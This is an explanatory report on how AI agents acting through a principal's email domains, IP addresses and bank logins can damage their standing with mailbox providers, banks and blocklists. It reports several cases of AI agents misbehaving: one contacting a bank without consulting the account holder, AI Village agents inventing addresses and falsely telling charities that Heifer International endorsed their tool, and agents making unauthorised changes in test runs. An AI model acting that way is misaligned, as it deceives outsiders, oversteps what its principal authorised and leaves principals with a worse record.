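# How AI agents damage the account standing and reputation of the people they work for

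## What account standing is and how it differs from resources that get used up

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It sends email, fills in forms, calls other companies' software and sometimes moves money, mostly through accounts and addresses that belong to the person or company that set the task. Mailbox providers, websites, software services and banks record how those accounts and addresses are used, and use these records to decide whether to deliver a message, accept a login or open an account. An agent can therefore finish its task and still leave its user with a worse record.

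In an invented case, a small furniture maker asks its agent to find new suppliers of oak. The agent collects 400 addresses from the websites of sawmills and timber yards, many of them ordinary Gmail addresses, and emails every one from the company's own domain. Eleven reply with prices, and the agent reports success. Some of the other recipients, who have never heard of the company, report the email as spam. A week later the company's invoices start landing in its customers' spam folders, and nobody in the office connects this to the agent's emails.

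The mechanism is ordinary. The advice in Google's *Email sender guidelines* is to write only to people who signed up, because spam reports can lower a domain's reputation over time and send its later mail to spam. High complaint rates hurt delivery of every type of message, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, so invoices suffer along with the cold emails. Google asks senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of messages and never to reach 0.3%. If the furniture maker sent nothing else to Gmail that day, two complaints out of 400 would make 0.5%. (One bad day might do less harm than in the story, and a weekly repeat would do more.)

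Something similar happened to a real company without an AI agent. Gallagher's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes Bouncer, a startup that manages mailing lists for thousands of businesses. Just before the company's busiest time of year, its chief executive noticed that an email he had sent himself had not arrived. The company's mail was going to clients' spam folders, and getting back to the inbox took months.

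### Principals and borrowed identifiers

The furniture maker is the *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose accounts and identifiers it uses. The word comes from agency law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually picture two parties, the agent and whoever gives it an objective, while agency law has a third, the outsider the agent deals with. The outsider matters most here because it keeps the record. AI developers sometimes use "principal" more widely. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* counts Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as principals. Here the word means only the party whose accounts the agent uses.

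*Standing* is the record or judgement that another party holds about a principal's identifier and relies on when deciding how to treat it later. An *identifier* is whatever that party attaches the record to: a domain, an IP address, an account, a card, a device, or an API key (the secret string a program sends to a service to show whose account it is using). A sawmill owner's spam report about the furniture maker contributes to standing in this sense, but the owner's private irritation is not part of it.

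Agents rarely have identifiers of their own. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes them as account-level proxies, unlike older tools such as browser extensions, which may change how a page looks but leave the user to decide on and execute each transaction. An authorised agent reads, compares, drafts and fills in forms inside the user's account, but gains no separate right to be there. An outside observer may be unable to tell that an agent is involved. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that logs in with a customer's password has the same permissions as the customer, and that the bank's systems cannot tell the two apart.

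CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covered an Axios investigation in October 2026 which found that customers of major US banks were giving their logins to agents the banks had not vetted, against the banks' terms. Most of these agents were following their users' instructions, but some were not, including one that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder.

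Contracts also treat the agent's acts as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms, in force since November 24, 2026, that let the bank treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if the customer had made them. JPMorgan Chase does not want outside agents in customer accounts. But National Law Review reports that under the bank's new terms, which take effect on January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does.

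*AI Agents and the Law* makes a decent argument for holding principals to account. If principals could keep the gains from their agents' actions and disown the harms, outsiders could not trust agents and would stop dealing with them. The paper also notes that when nobody discloses the agent's role, the outsider can treat the agent as if it were the principal. A mailbox provider hardly needs this legal doctrine, since it sees only a domain. The drawback is that the principal's record can worsen in the same way whether the principal ordered the conduct or never knew of it.

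### Money, tokens and quota

A *consumable resource* is a resource that shrinks by a countable amount when used, such as money, request quotas or tokens (the units of text by which model providers commonly bill). Whoever runs the agent can check the balance, subtract what a task used and top it up afterwards.

Gmail illustrates the difference, because a burst of mail can exceed a quota and damage the sender's reputation at the same time. When a sender exceeds its quota, Gmail typically rejects the message with error code 4.7.28, so the sender learns of the problem at once. Google advises the sender to stop for at least ten minutes, try again over a single connection, and then add connections one at a time. If recipients of the same burst report it as spam, the sending program gets no error code and no measure of how much the reports hurt the sender's reputation. Google's guidance on recovering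 from spam reports is also much vaguer, saying that a better complaint rate can take time to improve how Gmail classifies the sender's mail.

Unlike a bank balance, standing can also grow through ordinary use. A domain that regularly sends wanted mail earns a better reputation, and Google notes that a low complaint rate makes a sender more resilient to occasional spikes. A new domain has no sending reputation, and leaving it idle does not build one. Nylas' *Email deliverability for Agent Accounts*, documentation from a company that sells mailboxes for agents, advises customers with a new domain to raise volume over roughly four weeks while real recipients open and reply. The benefit is harder to find with a bank login, because a well-behaved customer mostly just avoids acquiring bad entries.

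*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets in which AI agents sell services, treats reputation as an asset because a better one attracts more demand, supports larger transactions and raises future revenue. An agent in these markets weighs the value of its reputation against what it could gain by cheating. The risk of losing that reputation restrains the agent, provided that a new identity is not too easy to obtain. The furniture maker's agent does not face this restraint because the reputation at risk is the company's.

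Running out of a consumable resource can also damage account standing. If an agent overdraws its principal's bank account, the debt is an exact sum. But if nobody repays it and the bank closes the account, the bank may report the closure to a company that other banks consult about applicants, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in *When can I be denied a checking account based on my past banking history?*. The customer can't simply pay to have that entry removed.

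Classifications of agent risk separate wasted resources from damaged reputation. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for agents and a taxonomy of their risks, lists wasteful execution (using too much time, computing or money on a task) as a way of failing. It lists reputational harm among ten kinds of real-world harm and defines it as damage to someone's reputation, trustworthiness or social relationships. None of the ten specifically mentions an account's record with a provider.

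### Four properties of standing

Account standing differs from resources that get used up in four ways: another party holds the record, the record attaches to an identifier, it outlasts the task, and the principal can see little of it. A mail domain and a bank login both have these properties, to different degrees.

**Another party holds the record.** Google rates the furniture maker's domain based on the mail it observes from that domain, including how Gmail users react, and other mailbox providers do their own monitoring. The company can change its behaviour and wait for the rating to improve, but it cannot edit the rating. If an agent wrecks the company's customer database, an engineer can restore it from a backup, but the company cannot restore Google's rating that way. When an agent uses a bank login, the bank keeps a record, and a reporting company may keep another. According to the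 CFPB, banks and credit unions report suspected fraud and forced closures to companies such as ChexSystems and Early Warning Services.

**Account standing attaches to an identifier.** For email, the identifier is the domain or IP address, regardless of who uses it. Google warns that when several senders share an IP address, the conduct of any one of them affects the reputation of all. The furniture maker could buy a new domain for a few dollars, but the new domain would have no history, and customers know the old one. In banking, the reporting companies compile an individual's account history, so changing a password or moving to a new bank doesn't remove a bad entry.

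**Account standing outlasts the task.** Any sender that comes close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours permanently becomes a "bulk sender" with Google. This status is not a penalty in itself, but it subjects the sender to stricter rules. Moving the campaign to a subdomain does not help, because Google adds up mail from all subdomains of the same primary domain. The furniture maker's 400 emails fall well short of the threshold, but an agent with a longer list could reach it in an afternoon. Bank records last longer than most dips in email reputation. Negative entries generally stay on ChexSystems and Early Warning Services reports for five years, and certain ones for up to seven, according to *How long does negative information stay on ChexSystems and/or EWS consumer reports?* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator.

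**Account standing is mostly hidden.** Email is a partial exception, because Google shows domain owners part of the record. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes a free view of a domain's complaint rate and its reputation, which is rated Bad, Low, Medium or High. The figures usually arrive within a day but can take longer, and some may be missing on days when the domain sends little mail, which for a small company could be most days. The complaint rate can also be misleading. Once Gmail sends much of a domain's mail to spam, fewer recipients see it in their inbox and report it, so the displayed rate can drop to zero when the domain's delivery problems are at their worst.

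Bank customers may not know when their account standing has been damaged. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that applied from May until the November update committed the bank to try to give notice before ending online access, but did not require it to give notice or to restore access after a breach of the terms. A customer may first learn of an entry at a reporting company when another bank turns down their application. An agent using the customer's password leaves no separate audit trail, so the customer may struggle to tell which actions were the agent's.

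### Standing as a side effect

A *side effect* is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. The idea has a history in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be too many other things the robot could damage to list them all. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. One remedy the paper discusses is to give the agent a limited "budget" of impact, but somebody must first define impact and find a way to measure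 it.

The change to the furniture maker's domain reputation was a side effect of the agent's work. The agent's objective covered suppliers and prices, and the change happened in records at Google, outside the environment the agent was working in. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives sending an email as an example of a tool call whose side effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

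An agent can cause this kind of side effect without disobeying anyone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that agents made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the test runs in which they met their goal. But if the furniture maker had approved the 400 emails, a check for unauthorised changes would have found nothing wrong. Amodei and colleagues regarded avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests. Here the emails first do a small harm to the people who open them without ever having wanted them, and those people's complaints then bring some of the harm back to the principal.

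### Why "wear and tear" fits poorly

Damage to the standing of a principal's accounts differs from wear and tear. Proper use of a domain can improve its standing, while even a well-driven van wears a little with every mile. Small losses of standing also often have no effect until their total crosses a threshold.

Email reputation is the form of account standing that most resembles a resource that gets used up. Google says the effect of spam complaints on delivery is graduated. For bulk senders, complaint rates above 0.1% already hurt delivery, and rates of 0.3% or more hurt it further. But a bulk sender whose rate exceeds 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. The same increase of 0.05 percentage points would therefore leave a domain that started at 0.04% within Google's recommended range, at 0.09%, but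 would push one that started at 0.26% past the 0.3% limit, to 0.31%.

The loss of a bank login is less gradual. The login can work normally until the day the bank ends access. This makes it hard to attribute a fair share of the damage to any one task. The damage from the furniture maker's 400 emails depends on what the domain sent before them and what it sends next, and the batch that crosses a threshold may be no worse than earlier ones.

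## How mailbox providers score a sender

When an email arrives, the mailbox provider works out which domain is responsible for it and checks how recipients reacted to that domain's earlier mail. That history helps determine whether the provider puts the message in the inbox, sends it to the spam folder, or refuses it. The provider then adds recipients' reactions to the new message to the domain's record. Google published a fair amount about how Gmail did this in 2006 and 2007. It keeps today's formula secret, but the older descriptions and the current rules for senders explain much of how an agent's emails can harm a domain's reputation.

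### Tying a message to a domain

Anyone can type any address into an email's "From" line, so providers rely on three standards to check it. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiver can check against a key the domain publishes. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the domain in the "From" line and lets its owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

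Unwanted messages can pass all of these checks. Spammers were among the first to adopt authentication, as Singaraju and Kang noted in *RepuScore* (2007), a proposal for organisations to pool what they know about senders. For a company with an agent, authentication mainly determines who is blamed for the agent's emails. The furniture maker's agent sends through the company's own mail system, so its emails pass the checks and count towards the company's reputation.

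Singaraju and Kang wanted to score domains instead of IP addresses, partly because an organisation could escape a bad reputation by moving its mail to another provider. Providers now score both. According to Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations*, a domain that authenticates its mail properly should have a consistent reputation whichever IP address it sends from. Running the agent on a separate server would therefore do little to protect the company. Yahoo's *FAQs* also list URL reputation among the factors Yahoo considers, so a link to the company's website might connect the company to mail sent from an unrelated domain.

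### Collecting the evidence

Gmail's early system kept a count of spam and a count of wanted mail for each source, such as a domain or an IP address. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explains that automatic filters added to both counts, as did users when they clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Google defined spam as anything the user did not want, so even a polite, truthful and legal email could count against its sender.

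Google still says that the spam that lowers a domain's reputation includes both messages that Gmail flagged by itself and messages that recipients reported. Gmail flags more mail from a domain with a poor reputation and then counts that mail against the domain, which can lower its reputation further. Recipients can break this cycle by clicking "Not spam", but Taylor and colleagues observed that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder. Many users also rarely or never used the reporting buttons, so a fairly small group supplied much of the evidence.

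Yahoo warns that sending email to people who do not read it also harms the sender's reputation, and a diagnostic tool in Gmail's dashboards flags domains whose recipients do not open or interact with their mail. The furniture maker's emails to the 389 addresses that never answered may have hurt its reputation even where nobody complained.

An agent can also damage its principal's domain by how it handles incoming mail. Google tells companies not to mark internal messages as spam, because doing so can lower their own domain's reputation. An agent told to clear out a cluttered inbox could easily mark the staff newsletter as spam.

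### Updating the score

Taylor and colleagues say only that Google computed a reputation score from its counts, and that scores changed over time, sometimes very quickly. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarises an earlier paper by Taylor in which the score was a percentage, with 0 for a source of pure spam and 100 for a source of none. Neither account gives the weight of old behaviour against new. RepuScore does have a published formula for this:

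$$R_t = a \cdot R_{t-1} + (1-a) \cdot g_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the sender's score after period $t$, $R_{t-1}$ is the score before it, and $g_t$ is the share of the period's mail that was good. The constant $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. When $a$ is high, the score rises and falls slowly.

Suppose each period is a day and $a$ is 0.9. (No mailbox provider has said that it uses these numbers.) A company starts at 0.99. Its agent then runs a campaign, and for three days only half of the company's mail is good, so $g$ is 0.5. The score falls to 0.941, then 0.897, then 0.857. The agent then stops, and 99% of the mail is good again. After a week the score is only 0.926, and it takes 25 days to pass 0.98. Each good day closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the recovery slows as the score nears 0.99.

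Singaraju and Kang decided that this version was too lenient on spammers, who could build up a good score and then exploit it, so they changed the rule to make the score rise slowly but fall fast when $a$ is high. (Their printed equation has the two cases reversed, judging by the text and the simulation results.) If the weights swap whenever a day's mail is worse than the current score, one day at 0.5 cuts the company's score from 0.99 to 0.549, and the score takes 36 days to pass 0.98 again. Two more bad days add just one day to the recovery. Stopping the campaign after the first day would have cut the recovery from 25 days to 16 under the original formula, but under the revised one almost all the damage is done by then, before anyone has had a chance to look at the figures.

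Whether Gmail's score behaves like this is unknown. The slow recovery that Google warns about would fit either version.

The formula also ignores volume. One unwanted email out of two gives the same $g$ as 5,000 out of 10,000. When Singaraju and co-authors deployed RepuScore at two organisations, they found that swings in volume hid senders' real reputations, and they added volume to the calculation. Without such a correction, if an agent sends only ten emails on a Sunday, they could count as much as a full working day of invoices.

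The formula also needs a starting score for new senders. A score that is too high lets a new spammer send freely for a long time, while one that is too low keeps honest newcomers from getting their mail through. Singaraju and Kang's experiments favoured a start between 0.5 and 0.7, well below the score of an established good sender. Under their scheme, a company that gives its agent a brand-new domain would start at about that level, with little room for mistakes.

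### From score to folder

The 2006 version of Gmail's system used two cut-offs. As Metro describes it, Gmail treated mail from senders who scored below the lower cut-off as spam and let in mail from those who scored above the upper one (he suggests 5% and 80%). A statistical filter judged the rest. Buchheit (2007), the creator of Gmail, quotes the paper's findings in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*. Spam domains clustered around zero, and most other domains scored between 90 and 100. Many of those in between were legitimate bulk senders with sloppy habits. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to whitelist it.

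With cut-offs like these, the company in the illustration would have noticed no change after its three bad days under the original formula, because its score of 0.857 would be above 80%. Under the revised formula, its score would have dropped to about 0.5, and its mail would have gone through the statistical filter for more than a week.

More recently, Google has rated domains as High, Medium, Low or Bad. Gmail rarely marks mail from a High domain as spam. Mail from a Medium domain usually gets through unless there is a notable increase in spam, and mail from a Low domain is likely to go to the spam folder. Gmail almost always rejects mail from a Bad domain or marks it as spam. Reputation is only one of many factors in delivery, according to Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface*. Yahoo says it does not usually send mail to the spam folder for poor reputation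 alone, but may do so when poor reputation is combined with another fault, such as disguised links.

Individual recipients can also override the provider's general judgment of a sender. Gmail is less likely to mark a message as spam if the sender is in the recipient's contacts, and if a recipient has reported a sender, that sender's later messages go to the spam folder. The furniture maker's regular customers may keep receiving its invoices while newer customers stop seeing them, which makes the problem harder to recognise.

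Google has good reason to keep the details of its scoring secret. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting the spam folder from most to least spam-like to help users find wrongly flagged messages. But spammers regularly test whether their messages get through, and they could have used the order to see how close they had come. Because of this secrecy, an honest company also can't find out how much one campaign hurt its reputation.

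### Gmail's complaint limits

The complaint limits of 0.1% and 0.3% are public, and Google calculates each sender's rate daily.

Google calculates a sender's spam rate from the messages that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients, a term its help page does not define. The rate is the percentage of those messages that the recipients marked as spam. A message that Gmail sent to the spam folder doesn't count unless the recipient moves it out. The published rate covers only mail with a valid DKIM signature.

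One complaint in 200 messages is a rate of 0.5%, well over the 0.3% limit. If Gmail had put half of those messages in the spam folder, the rate would be 1%, because only messages delivered to the inbox count. A sender that receives one complaint in a day needs at least 334 counted messages to stay below 0.3%, and more than 1,000 to stay below 0.1%. Most small companies send far fewer than that to Gmail users, so a single complaint puts them over the limit for that day. Google does not say how it treats such small samples, though it would be odd for Gmail to penalize a small sender heavily for one complaint.

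A bulk sender whose spam rate goes above 0.3% loses Google's help with delivery problems, which Google calls mitigation, just when it is likely to need that help most. Small senders may also struggle to get help, because Google says a domain may need to send a certain amount of mail before anyone can analyse its request.

In November 2025, Google began to step up temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks its requirements. Its listed penalties for technical faults, such as missing authentication or an unencrypted connection, are rejection and spam foldering. The listed penalty for a complaint rate above 0.3%, or for taking more than 48 hours to honour an unsubscribe request, is the loss of mitigation. Complaints also lower the domain's reputation, so their full effect is worse than the listed penalty.

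### Becoming a bulk sender in one day

Google permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender once it sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in a single day. Messages from subdomains count toward the total, so in Google's example, a sender reaches it with 2,500 messages from solarmora.com and 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com. Many campaigns aimed at businesses stay under the threshold because mail to Google Workspace accounts, which companies pay for and often use with their own domains, does not count.

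The stricter rules for bulk senders are mostly about authentication. Anyone who emails Gmail users must set up SPF or DKIM, but a bulk sender needs both, as well as a DMARC record and a "From" domain that matches its SPF or DKIM domain. Its marketing messages must also offer one-click unsubscribe. If a bulk sender doesn't meet these requirements, Gmail may slow down or reject its ordinary mail too.

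An agent can make its user a permanent bulk sender in a single run. Suppose a shop has 6,000 customers with Gmail addresses and asks its agent to tell them about new opening hours. An employee might have sent the messages in batches over a week, or asked someone technical first. An agent with access to a mailing tool can send them all in one morning. Google would then classify the shop as a bulk sender permanently, even if every customer wanted the message. The shop would also have less time to fix its settings than an older bulk sender had, because Google enforces its rules on a faster timetable for domains that had not sent more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts since January 1, 2024.

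Sending email too quickly is a risk in itself. Google warns that suddenly doubling the usual volume can lead to rate limits or a drop in reputation. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* recommends sending one message per second rather than 60 at once followed by a minute's pause. Yahoo may treat a sudden spike as a sign that someone has broken into the sender's account. Software sends in bursts unless someone limits its rate, so an agent that works through a list as fast as its tools allow will produce the bursts that both companies warn about.

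Senders recover slowly from a burst of email. After delivery delays, Google recommends sending nothing for 15 minutes, testing with one message, staying below the earlier volume for 24 hours, and then typically raising the volume by 25% to 100% a day. An agent told to finish today has little reason to follow that schedule.

### Yahoo and Outlook.com

Yahoo's complaint limit is also 0.3%, and Yahoo too bases the rate on mail delivered to the inbox. It won't specify how much mail makes someone a bulk sender, beyond calling the volume "significant". It evaluates mail continuously rather than daily, and may delay mail from a domain with a high complaint rate. Yahoo also counts forged mail towards a domain's volume, so a company could in principle become a bulk sender because of forgeries it knew nothing about. Its authentication and unsubscribe requirements are close to Google's, including a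 two-day deadline for honouring unsubscribe requests.

Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* for Outlook.com, domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day have had to pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC since May 5, 2025. Mail that fails goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may refuse it if the problem continues. Once a domain has reached the threshold, Microsoft expects all of that domain's messages to comply, according to *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. The policy page gives no limit for complaints.

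Two of Microsoft's other rules are easy for an agent to break. After a permanent refusal, a sender must not resend the message to the same person, and after several refusals it must stop writing to that person altogether. An agent that retries every failed step will break this rule without meaning to. Microsoft also forbids "namespace mining", which means checking whether addresses exist without sending them any mail. An agent that has guessed a supplier's address might do this to avoid a failed delivery.

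### Bounces and sending services

Unlike a complaint, a hard bounce (a permanent delivery failure) can happen without anyone reading the message. A wrong address is enough, and language models can invent hundreds of plausible ones. According to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, mailbox providers and anti-spam organisations often use high bounce rates to detect careless senders. Some of those organisations publish blocklists that many mail servers check.

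Many companies send their mail through a service such as Amazon SES (Simple Email Service), run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. SES customers often share IP addresses, and AWS restricts accounts partly to protect their shared reputation. AWS advises customers to keep hard bounces below 2%, puts an account under review at 5% and may stop it from sending at 10%. AWS's *How do I avoid Amazon SES email high bounce rates?* recommends keeping the complaint rate under 0.1%, and AWS lists a rate of 0.5% or more among its reasons for pausing an account's sending.

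A customer under review can keep sending while it fixes the problem. AWS may skip the review stage if the problem is very serious or if the account has been under review several times for the same problem. The customer has to find the cause and explain what will prevent a repeat, not just end the offending campaign. Finding and explaining the cause could be awkward if it was an agent's decision that nobody wrote down.

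AWS measures a customer's bounce rate over a "representative volume", an amount of mail that reflects how the customer usually sends, rather than over a fixed number of days. The same mistake can therefore have very different results. Suppose a company's agent sends 300 emails and 260 bounce. If the representative volume also includes 10,000 delivered emails, the bounce rate is 2.5%, a little above the recommended level. If it includes only 2,000, the rate is 11.3%, and AWS may stop all email from the account, including password resets and order confirmations.

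### What the sender can see

Refusals are the easiest problem to spot, because the receiving server returns a code and a reason. Codes that start with 4 indicate temporary failures, and those that start with 5 indicate permanent ones. At Gmail, 4.7.27 means that a message failed SPF and Gmail is limiting the sender's rate, while 5.7.25 means that Gmail blocked the message because the sending server's IP address lacks a proper DNS record. Outlook.com's 550 5.7.515 error includes the domain that failed authentication. An agent can read and report these codes, and can sometimes fix the fault.

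When AWS pauses a customer's email sending, it emails a notice to the address on file for the AWS account. That address may differ from the one the company uses for its campaigns, so the people running the campaigns may not see the notice. The notice normally gives only a general description, such as a problem with bounces, and the customer has to find the cause.

When a provider accepts a message and puts it in the spam folder, it doesn't notify the sender. The sending software records a delivery, just as it would for a message that reached the inbox. The furniture maker's agent could truthfully report that Gmail had accepted all of its messages while many of them sat unread in spam folders. Google also cautions that low open rates are not necessarily an accurate sign that messages are going to spam.

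A domain's owner can learn more from Google's Postmaster Tools if somebody has registered the domain there and checks the daily figures. A newer compliance page averages several days of data and can take up to seven days to show a fix.

Google is phasing out the reputation rating. The new version of Postmaster Tools omits it because, according to Google, most senders could not easily act on it, it was slow to reflect changes in their behaviour, and it could mislead them. Google's notice says that it has postponed retiring the old version, but Customer.io's *Google Postmaster Tools*, help documentation from a company that sends marketing email, says that all senders are on the new one as of 2026. If that is right, a company can still see its complaint rate and technical faults, but no longer Gmail's overall rating of its domain. Google has promised new dashboards.

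Yahoo reports complaints in more detail. A company that enrols its domain in Yahoo's Complaint Feedback Loop receives a copy of each message that a user reports as spam, with full headers and the original text. The furniture maker could use these copies to trace complaints to its agent's emails if it had enrolled beforehand. Yahoo has also added a page that shows senders their complaint rate and how many messages were delivered, as Yahoo product manager Clea Moore announced.

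### Emails from the AI Village

The clearest public example of agents sending this sort of mail comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks in 2025. Some pitched charities a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and others pitched games journalists a daily puzzle. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

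If 40 of the 300 emails arrived, 87% failed. Some of those failures may not count as hard bounces, but a company that sent little other mail would probably still have exceeded Amazon SES's 10% limit. A single complaint from the 40 real recipients would also have produced a complaint rate of 2.5%, more than eight times Gmail's upper limit.

Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims, which would not have helped the sender's reputation. The one charity that answered, Heifer International, declined the tool, but the agents then told other organisations that Heifer had validated it or was even using it around the world. Two other models in the project, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, sent only seven emails each, and Gemini's were truthful, so the risk to a domain may depend a good deal on which model a company uses.

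In December 2025, agents in the same project sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, who objected angrily in public. These emails went to real people, so few would have bounced. The danger was spam complaints, because a stranger who resents an automated thank-you note can easily mark it as spam. An agent that finds correct addresses lowers its bounce rate but also reaches more people who can report its mail.

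The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email. Tekofsky's article is about whether the models tell the truth and doesn't report bounce rates, complaint rates or changes in sender reputation. No such figures appear to be public for the thank-you emails either, so any damage to the sending domain can only be inferred from the providers' rules.

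## How IP addresses and domains get onto blocklists and come off them

A *blocklist* is a published list of IP addresses or domains that mail servers and others use to refuse traffic, so a single entry can stop a company's mail at many providers. Gmail's rating of a domain, by contrast, is private and affects only mail to Gmail users. An agent that sends unsolicited email can get its principal's domain or IP address onto a blocklist even if nobody complains, because some of the addresses it finds online or guesses exist only to catch spammers.

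The first such list dates from 1997, when the internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began recording the IP addresses that had sent them spam. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), many network managers wanted to use the list but not in its original format. Rand and Vixie therefore republished it through DNS, the system that computers use to look up domain names, and DNS became the standard way to distribute blocklists.

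### Looking up an address

When one mail server connects to another to deliver a message, the receiving server can see the sender's IP address. It reverses the order of the address's four numbers, adds the blocklist's name, and asks DNS whether an entry with that name exists. In Levine's example, the blocklist is called bad.example.com and the sender's address is 192.0.2.99:

```
Query:   99.2.0.192.bad.example.com
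Answer:  127.0.0.2
```

A DNS query to a blocklist returns a code in the form of an IP address if the address being checked is listed, and a reply that no such name exists if it is not. The receiving server can refuse mail from a listed address or count the listing towards a spam score. Many lists attach a short reason to each entry, which servers often copy into their refusals.

Spamhaus, which runs some of the most widely used blocklists, returns different codes for different problems. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, 127.0.0.2 indicates a known spam source and 127.0.0.4 a compromised machine. Codes that begin with 127.255.255 mean that the query failed, for example because it came through a public DNS service. An agent that writes a quick script to check its company's address could mistake one of these errors for a listing and try to fix a reputation problem that doesn't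 exist.

Anyone can check whether Spamhaus lists an address or domain, but Spamhaus rarely reveals its specific criteria for listing one. Each mail provider decides what to do about a listing, and Spamhaus doesn't block the mail itself.

### Spamhaus's main lists

The table draws on Spamhaus's description of its original blocklist and on its pages *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)*, *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)*, *Policy Blocklist (PBL)* and *Domain Blocklist (DBL)*.

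| List | What it holds | What leads to an entry | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | 30,000 to 40,000 entries for addresses and ranges that spammers control or use | Investigators find unsolicited bulk email or other abuse | The network's owner requests removal |
| Combined Spam Sources (CSS) | 2 to 4 million entries for senders of low-reputation mail | Automated systems detect unsolicited mail, badly kept mailing lists or hacked accounts | Usually expires three days after the last detection; removal on request, within limits |
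| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | About 2 million addresses of compromised devices | Automated systems detect malware, break-ins or certain proxy apps | Expires some time after the behaviour stops; removal on request |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | More than 1.4 billion addresses that should not deliver mail directly | The network's policy, or Spamhaus's own research | A user requests an exclusion, if the network allows it |
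| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | Domains with a poor reputation | Several signs of spam, fraud or malware, mostly found automatically | Expires when the domain stops meeting the criteria; removal on request |

A campaign like the furniture maker's would most likely put the sending IP address on the CSS or the domain on the DBL. Both lists require several signals, so one stray email should not be enough to cause a listing.

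Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, whatever the message says, so even researchers sending helpful warnings risk being blocklisted. For *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of faulty email settings, researchers sent 111,951 notices to the operators of affected domains. To avoid blocklists, they used a dedicated server and sent one message per second, a rate at which all the notices would take about 31 hours to send.

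The PBL can cause an agent's mail to be refused even if the agent hasn't annoyed anybody. Suppose the company's mailing tool fails, and the agent writes a script that delivers messages straight from the office's broadband connection. The PBL contains almost 40% of routable IPv4 addresses (the older and still more common type in email). If the office's address is one of them, servers that use the list will refuse the mail, though the company's reputation has not changed. To get the mail accepted by these servers, the agent needs to log in to a proper mail server and send through that.

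The XBL is a greater danger to agents that install software. A "free VPN" app that lets strangers send traffic through the user's connection can trigger a listing, and an agent might install one to get past a website's block. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recorded the traffic through machines in the United States and China running software from three services that pay people for spare bandwidth. The traffic included 549,000 different spam messages addressed to 2.29 million recipients. The study is a couple of years old and covers only three services, but an office that joined such a network would be letting people it could not vet use its IP address.

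### Why agents hit spam traps

A *spam trap* is an email address, in most cases with no ordinary user, that its owner watches to see who sends it unsolicited mail. Spamhaus' *Spamtraps* explains that trap owners plant some of them where a person browsing a website would not look, such as a page's source code. A program that reads the source code collects them along with the real addresses, so the furniture maker's agent could easily have picked up a few among its 400. Trap owners also buy expired domains, so the old address of a sawmill that closed years ago may now be a trap. Mailbox providers turn abandoned addresses into traps too, typically after rejecting all mail to them for a year or more.

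Guessing email addresses is at least as risky as collecting them. Some spam-trap domains accept mail to any name, so every guess appears to succeed. According to DomainTools, an internet security company, the most common traps come from other senders' guesses. Mail server operators search their logs for non-existent users that somebody has tried to reach, and turn those addresses into traps. A guess that bounces today could therefore reach a trap next year. DomainTools advises operators to leave out names close to those of real users, so misspelling a real user's name is safer than inventing a user. An agent that can't find a name might try an address such as admin@ or postmaster@, but real people read mail sent to these addresses, and some use the unsolicited mail they receive to decide whom to block.

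Spam Resource's *Spamtraps Aren't a Hygiene Problem* (2026) points out that many spam traps accept mail without bouncing it or generating complaints. Most of the addresses that agents in the AI Village invented failed visibly. An agent that learned from those failures by dropping addresses that bounced would keep the traps, so its delivery rate would improve while its principal's reputation got worse.

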